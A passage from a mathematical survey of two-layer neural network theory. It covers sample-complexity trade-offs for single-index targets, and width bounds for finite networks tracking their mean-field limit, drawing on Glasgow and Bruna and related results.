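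Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also look for conditions under which the required computation is no longer exponential. If the weight vectors stay on the unit sphere, its curvature helps the noise spread the neurons, and the logarithmic Sobolev constant is at least c₁d − c₂β, with c₁ and c₂ positive. Training is then fast as long as β is a small enough multiple of d. But β must exceed the relative entropy between a good neuron distribution and the uniform one, divided by the tolerated error. If the neurons must have a fixed alignment s with one direction, this relative entropy is about −(d/2) log(1 − s²), which also grows in proportion to d. The guarantee of fast training therefore applies only to targets whose neurons spread over nearly all directions, which excludes targets that depend on a fixed number of directions.

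### The best attainable trade-off

For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, about d examples contain enough information to find q, but finding it in polynomial time can require more. The best-studied lower bound is for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages with limited precision. To run in polynomial time, these algorithms need at least about max(d, d^(k*/2)) examples, where k* is the generative exponent. Strictly, the bound applies to detecting whether the labels depend on the inputs at all, which is generally assumed to be no harder than finding q.

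Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, reach this bound, up to logarithms, with a two-layer network for every generative exponent. Their gradient-based algorithm differs from ordinary gradient descent: it builds on label transformation and loss smoothing, and perturbs the weights during training. If only k coordinates of q are non-zero, with k much smaller than √d, a version of the method needs about k^(k*) examples.

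The following comparison ignores constants and logarithms:

| Method | Target | Examples | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-product kernel | Quartic polynomial | At least d⁴ | Polynomial |
| Projected gradient descent on a wide network | Restricted even quartic | d^3.1 are enough | Polynomial |
| One pass of stochastic gradient descent, one neuron | Information exponent k ≥ 3 | d^(k−1) | Polynomial |
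| Modified gradient algorithm | Generative exponent k* | d^(k*/2), or d if k* ≤ 2 | Polynomial |
| Noisy training of a wide network | Any fixed number of directions | d | Exponential in d |

The last three methods need very different numbers of examples for the link function z² exp(−z²), for which both exponents are 4. With d = 1,000, one pass of stochastic gradient descent needs about a billion examples, the modified algorithm a million and noisy training a thousand. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with this function, the required number of examples did grow roughly as d². Noisy training can need fewer examples than the lower bound because that bound applies only to algorithms that run in polynomial time.

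Even polynomials have generative exponent 2, so about d examples are enough to learn the quartic targets of Theorem 3.4. The theorem uses d^3.1 examples, far more than this optimum, and the calculation behind that exponent suggests that much of the gap comes from the proof.

For quadratic targets, one pass of stochastic gradient descent needs d log d examples. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Mondelli, 2026) shows that repeated training on the full sample also needs d log d examples if the loss keeps only the correlation between label and neuron, but that cutting off the activation at large values reduces this to about d.

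The matrix M̂ suggests why. Among 3,000 examples, the largest label is typically almost 9. For d = 1,000, the example with that label gives M̂ an eigenvalue of nearly 3 by itself, twice the signal, and a neuron can turn towards its input xⱼ instead of q. But when w points along xⱼ, w·xⱼ is about √d, or 32, where a truncated activation is flat, so the example no longer attracts the neuron. Mondelli also proves that, with the squared loss and small initial weights, about d examples and log d steps are enough to recover q exactly.

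When the number of samples n is proportional to the input dimension d, the ratio n/d determines whether a network learns the relevant directions. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, derive a threshold for n/d in a class of two-layer networks of fixed width. Gradient descent first learns the directions associated with large gradients. The gradients then become small, and further progress depends on directions in which the empirical risk curves downwards. The spectrum of the Hessian at this stage changes abruptly at the threshold. Montanari and Wang connect this delayed second stage with grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises.

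## How wide must the network be when training is long?

The general approximation bound contains the factor exp(KT), so it is informative only up to a training time T of order log N. With exponent 4 and d = 1,024, neurons start nearly perpendicular to the target and take a time of about 512/c to leave that position, where c measures the pull of the target. Even if K were only as large as c, exp(KT) would be about 10²²² by then, and the bound would require about 10⁴⁴⁴ neurons.

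The bound is this large because it allows every neuron's error to grow, at every moment, as fast as the most unstable neuron's. Glasgow and colleagues instead follow each neuron's error separately and show that, for some targets, a width polynomial in d is enough even when the training time is polynomial in d. This is apparently the first such result for networks with one hidden layer.

### The gap between a neuron and its twin

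As before, pair each neuron wᵢ with a twin w̄ᵢ that starts at the same point and follows the infinite-width equation. All weight vectors have length 1, and the output weights do not train. The gap Δᵢ = wᵢ − w̄ᵢ changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two velocities. To compute it, one can turn the twin's situation into the real neuron's in four moves: replace ρ_t by the N twins, shift the other twins to the real neurons' positions, shift the twin itself, and replace the population risk by the risk on n examples. The two shifts produce terms proportional to the gaps, so

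dΔᵢ/dt = LᵢΔᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + eᵢ.

The matrix Lᵢ is the local Hessian, the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. It equals minus the second derivative of Ψ along the sphere. The gap grows where Ψ curves downwards, because neighbouring neurons move apart there, and shrinks where Ψ curves upwards.

Hᵢⱼ is the interaction Hessian, the mixed second derivative of U at w̄ᵢ and w̄ⱼ. It measures how a displacement of neuron j changes the force on neuron i. The last term, eᵢ, contains the sampling errors, of order 1/√N and 1/√n, and terms quadratic in the gaps.

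### Unstable neurons do not stay unstable for long

Leave the interaction aside for a moment, and take a target with one direction q and information exponent k. While a neuron's alignment s is small, its velocity is v(s) = c s^(k−1). A small error in s then grows at the relative rate

v′(s) = (k−1) v(s)/s.

The alignment grows at the relative rate v(s)/s, so the error grows exactly like s^(k−1). The local Hessian is at most a constant times the velocity divided by the alignment, a property Glasgow and colleagues call self-concordance. A neuron can be very unstable only while its alignment is growing quickly, which cannot last because the alignment never exceeds 1.

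For k = 4 and d = 1,024, a typical alignment grows from 1/32 to order one, so an early error grows by a factor of about 32³, or 32,768, instead of 10²²². In general, the typical factor is d^((k−1)/2).

Neurons that start closer to perpendicular could amplify an error more, but they need longer to do so. For k above 2, doubling an alignment s takes a time of order 1/s^(k−2). A neuron that doubles its alignment within a time t must therefore start with an s of at least about t^(−1/(k−2)). Whether or not a neuron doubles its alignment, the error grows by at most a factor of order t^((k−1)/(k−2)).

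This argument fails for k = 2, where the doubling time does not depend on s. Over a long time T, the error in a neuron that starts within exp(−T) of the perpendicular can grow exponentially. Such neurons are extremely rare, and Glasgow and colleagues suggest that a proof could leave them out.

### How errors pass between neurons

The interaction term alone can only reduce the mean squared gap to leading order, as in the proof of Mahankali and colleagues. But combined with the local Hessian, it could cause a chain reaction in which one neuron escapes, amplifies its error 32,768-fold, and passes some of that error to a neuron that has yet to escape, which later amplifies it again, and so on. If ten groups of neurons passed on their errors in full, the total factor would be about 10⁴⁵, even though no single neuron had amplified the error by more than a power of d.

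For targets with one direction, two facts prevent this. First, the force between two neurons depends on their inner product raised to the power k−1. For neurons pointing in random directions, this power is about d^(−(k−1)/2), which cancels the later amplification. Second, few neurons are moving toward q at any one time, because their escape times are widely spread and they cover the last part of the path quickly. For k = 4 and d = 1,024, fewer than 1% of the neurons have alignments between 0.25 and 0.95 at time 512/c. In general this share is of order 1/T, so the errors passed to neurons moving toward q add up to a constant factor over all of training.

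Neurons that have arrived at q interact at full strength, and the proof needs a different argument for them. Suppose that 10% of these neurons have a gap of 1 in the same direction, the others have none, and Hᵢⱼ is close to the identity matrix. The interaction pushes every neuron back at speed 0.1. The displaced neurons approach their twins, but the other 90% move away from theirs, so the average size of the gap rises at a rate of 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. The length of the average gap vector, however, shrinks at a rate of 0.1. Glasgow and colleagues therefore track the sum of these two quantities, which falls in this example. For targets with several neurons, they replace the length of the average gap vector with a weighted sum built from the eigenfunctions of the interaction at the end of training.

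### What the 2025 theorem assumes and delivers

Theorem 1 of Glasgow and colleagues assumes a smooth activation and inputs with light tails. The remaining assumptions concern the target and the infinite-width dynamics:

- The target is itself a network of finitely many neurons with the same activation.
- No neuron amplifies its own error by more than a polynomial factor J in d and T.
- An error in one neuron causes new errors at an average rate of at most order 1/T among neurons that are still far from the target's neurons.
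- Close to a target neuron, Ψ curves upwards by at least a constant times the square root of the risk.
- Symmetries of the data and of the initial distribution can carry any target neuron to any other.

If N and n are large enough, the root-mean-square difference between the finite and infinite networks' outputs grows at most linearly with time, up to T. This proof depends on the upward curvature, because without it the same argument gives a factor of exp(√(CT)) for some constant C, which eventually exceeds every power of T.

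Theorem 2 verifies the assumptions for the target σ(q·x) with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. The activation σ is an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients, the lowest of them at degree k ≥ 4. The infinitely wide network reaches any fixed risk in a time of order d^((k−2)/2). A finite network follows it for that long if

N ≥ d^(13k) and n ≥ d^(11k).

For k = 4 and d = 32, this means about 10⁷⁸ neurons and 10⁶⁶ examples. The exponents are so large because the proof requires the sampling error to be below 1/(J⁴T³), where J is about d^(k−1). For k = 4, J⁴T³ is d¹⁵. Sampling errors fall as 1/√N, so the width N has to grow like the square of d¹⁵, which is d³⁰. Further factors raise this to about d⁴⁰, which the theorem rounds up to d⁵².

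The number of examples a kernel method needs grows as a power of d, with an exponent determined by the full degree of σ, whereas the number the network needs depends only on k. If a kernel needs about d^p examples for degree p, the theorem establishes an advantage for the network at k = 4 only when p exceeds 44.

Fixing the length of each neuron's weight vector also matters, because with a homogeneous activation and free lengths, an infinitely wide network can learn in a way that no network of polynomial width can. A tiny share of its neurons start with alignments above d^(−1/k), and these can grow exponentially in size until they dominate the output. The infinite network then learns in time of order d^((k−2)/k) instead of d^((k−2)/2). For k = 4 and d = 1,024, that is 32 instead of 1,024, up to constants. But only about one neuron in 65 million starts with an alignment above d^(−1/4), so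 a network with 10,000 neurons almost certainly has none. Glasgow and colleagues point out that unbounded output weights cause a similar problem.

### Agreement at a few thousand neurons

Glasgow and colleagues tested realistic widths by training networks of 4,096 to 32,768 neurons and comparing them with one of 65,536 neurons, which stood in for the infinite network. Each smaller network started with a subset of the large network's neurons and trained on the same examples in the same batches. They set d to 32 or 64, used 65,536 training examples, and ran every experiment three times.

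They chose six targets, most of which violate at least one assumption of Theorem 1:

| Target | Upward curvature near target neurons? | Symmetric target neurons? | Little error passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He₄ of one coordinate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of He₄ over a circle of directions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of He₄ and He₆ that differs from the activation | No | No | Yes |
| Six random neurons in a six-dimensional subspace | Yes | No | Probably |
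| Product of four ±1 inputs | Yes | No | Unknown |
| One ±1 input plus a product of four | Yes | No | No |

In all six cases, the mean squared difference in output fell at least as fast as 1/N as the width N grew, and it fell almost steadily during training. The squared average gap between paired neurons also scaled as 1/N, but the gap grew roughly in proportion to time. Glasgow and colleagues looked for a target for which a finite network departs from the limit, but did not find one.

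The design makes the wider networks look slightly better than they are. The network with 32,768 neurons shares half of the reference network's neurons, which halves the expected squared difference at the start of training. For the smallest network, the reduction is only about 6%.

The experiments suggest that the result holds without several of the assumptions the proof needs. Glasgow and colleagues still believe that polynomial width is enough only if most neurons amplify their errors by at most a polynomial factor. They would not expect polynomial width to suffice if a constant share of neurons came exponentially close to a saddle, although a little added noise might help. They call the need for the condition on passing errors "mysterious", because they see no way to prove the result without it but found agreement in a case that violates it. They expect the symmetry condition is not essential.

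The curvature condition excludes important cases. When the link function differs from the activation, as in the quartic problem of Mahankali and colleagues, the neurons end up at a mixture of alignments instead of a few isolated points. Nothing then pulls a displaced neuron back to its twin. But many arrangements of neurons compute the same function, so the outputs can still match when individual neurons have moved away from their twins.

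### A bound for all time

Glasgow and Bruna build on this idea in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*. "Weak" means that they compare the networks' outputs, not the positions of their neurons. They use only smoothness conditions and the speed at which the infinite network's risk falls, instead of conditions on the landscape near the target.

Let r(t) be the infinite network's excess risk, the part of its risk that does not come from label noise. The potential is an average of the remaining error times a neuron's output. Its second derivative is therefore an average of the same error times the output's second derivative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the local Hessian is at most C√r(t), with C a constant set by the activation and the data. Instability therefore fades as the network learns. Since the interaction term cannot increase the mean squared gap,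 the total amplification over all time is at most

exp(CS), with S = ∫₀^∞ √r(t) dt.

If r(t) falls like t^(−p), its square root falls like t^(−p/2), and the integral is finite exactly when p is greater than 2. So the central condition is that the risk falls faster than 1/t².

If S is finite, every neuron in the infinite network converges to a final position, because its speed is at most C√r(t) and so it travels no further than CS. The final distribution fits the target exactly, apart from label noise. S therefore cannot be finite for targets that the infinite network cannot fit, such as x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ when the relevant weights start at zero.

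Even with a finite S, the neurons may drift ever further from their twins. The finite sample of neurons exerts a small, persistent force, and some directions of motion barely affect the output. For one such direction, a simple model is

dX/dt = −λX + √λ ε,

where X is the displacement, √λ X is its effect on the output, and ε is the sampling error. X approaches ε/√λ, which can be arbitrarily large, but its effect on the output never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the displacement approaches 1 over a time of about 10,000, while the output changes by at most 0.01.

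The real equation also contains quadratic terms, which cannot be controlled if the gaps keep growing. Glasgow and Bruna therefore follow the gaps only up to a time t* of order N^(1/6). By then both networks are close to the target. Gradient flow cannot increase the finite network's risk, so both networks stay close to the target, and hence to each other.

If r(t) falls like t^(−p) with p greater than 2, this gives a bound on the mean squared difference in output that holds at all times and scales as

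(d/N)^(min(p, 6)/6),

up to logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with S. For p = 3 the bound falls like 1/√N, and from p = 6 onwards it falls like 1/N. Versions for a finite training set and finite steps show that numbers of neurons, examples and steps polynomial in d and 1/ε are enough to reach an excess risk of ε. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues needed a decay of only t^(−4) for deviations of the 1/N order in their 2020 central limit theorem, but they let N go to infinity before time.

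The quadratic target solved by hand lies exactly on the boundary. Its risk eventually falls like 1/(4t²), so the integral of its square root diverges like ½ log t. For this critical rate, Glasgow and Bruna obtain a weaker bound that scales as N^(−1/(3+5C)). Since C is at least 1 in their theorem, the bound scales at best as N^(−1/8), and halving it takes at least 256 times as many neurons.

The result is still useful when the initial plateau lasts a time of order log d, because exp(C log d) is a power of d. It does not help when the information exponent k is 4 or higher, because the risk then stays near its initial value for a time of order d^((k−2)/2). S is at least that large, so the bound is exponential in a power of d. The 2025 theorem covers these long plateaus, but only for targets made of a few neurons.

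### Does the risk fall fast enough?

Glasgow and Bruna tested the condition on ReLU networks. Each target depended on one input coordinate through a link function, and the link functions differed in smoothness. They trained both layers of a network with 32,768 neurons on 1,024 examples up to time 512. Doubling the width or the number of examples, or halving the step size, hardly changed the results.

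The integral of the square root of the risk levelled off for all four link functions with d = 128, and for all but the least smooth with d = 2. That exception agrees with theory. For d = 2 and a target density with γ derivatives, the local result of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues gives a rate of t^(−(γ+1)). The least smooth target has γ = 1, so its rate is t^(−2), which is again the critical case.

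In a second experiment, they solved the mean-field equation on a grid for neurons on a sphere in three dimensions. The risk fell fast enough for smooth target distributions but too slowly for a singular one, although training still converged.

These runs support the condition but don't prove it, because an integral that looks flat at time 512 could still diverge slowly. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU's gradient jumps. It therefore can't be combined with the convergence theorem of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, which guarantees a decay exponent of at least 2 + 2/d, just above the threshold, for ReLU networks in d dimensions.

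Practical problems may be less favourable, because the loss on many tasks falls more slowly than 1/t² in the empirical scaling laws that Glasgow and Bruna cite. If the excess risk fell like 1/√t, the integral would reach about 1,300 at time 10,000, and exp(CS) would be too large to be useful. Glasgow and Bruna do not know whether finite networks depart from the limit in such cases or whether the proof technique is too weak to show that they stay close.

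### Stability from weight decay

Some other all-time bounds don't require the risk to fall at a particular rate. Noise can provide the stability they need, but this usually requires exponentially long training. Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, use strong weight decay instead. They prove that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, stays close to its mean-field limit at all times with high probability.

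If the weight decay λ exceeds (A + B)L + M², each training step is a contraction, so earlier errors shrink over time. A bounds the labels, B bounds a neuron's output, M bounds the output's gradient with respect to the neuron's parameters, and L bounds how fast that gradient changes with those parameters.

But it also makes the neurons alike. Two neurons in the same network are updated using the same example and the same error, which is at most A + B. The difference between their gradients can push them apart at a relative rate of at most (A + B)L, while weight decay pulls them together at rate λ. Under the condition, all neurons therefore converge exponentially to a common position, and the network ends up computing a single neuron's function, so the theorem covers long training only where width brings little benefit.

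| Result | Main assumption | Time covered | Width required |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bound | Smooth interactions | Any fixed T | Exponential in T |
| Noisy training | Logarithmic Sobolev inequality | All time | Often exponential in d |
| Guillin and colleagues | Weight decay dominates the interaction | All time | Does not grow with time |
| Glasgow and colleagues | Few target neurons, with stability and symmetry | Polynomial in d | Polynomial in d |
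| Glasgow and Bruna | Risk falls faster than 1/t² after at most order log d | All time | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |

### Sufficient widths and observed widths

Both theorems require impractically wide networks. For the He₄ target with d = 32, the 2025 theorem requires 10⁷⁸ neurons, whereas 4,096 were enough in the experiment. In the all-time theorem, t* reaches 1 only at about 10²⁵ neurons for d = 32, even with the most favourable constants the theorem allows.

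These widths are sufficient, but the proofs give no reason to think they are necessary. Much of the excess comes from multiplying worst cases that do not occur together. For example, the 2025 analysis allows for a finite-width error of about d^(3/2)/√N in every neuron's velocity at all times. With d = 32 and N = 4,096, that is about 3 before logarithmic factors. For the activation He₄/√24, the actual error at the start is typically about 0.001, because randomly oriented neurons hardly interact. Since the error falls as 1/√N, overestimating it 2,000-fold raises the required width by a factor of four million.

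So the theorems are better read as statements about how the necessary width grows with d. For the problems they cover, they rule out exponential growth, which the general bound could not do. They don't show whether 1,000 or 100,000 neurons are enough for a particular task.

In the simulations, errors fall as 1/N from the smallest width onwards, but each target was tested at only one dimension and one training length. Glasgow and colleagues conjecture that for all these targets the error is at most a polynomial in d and t, divided by N. Testing this would require repeating the experiments over a range of dimensions and training for longer in higher dimensions.
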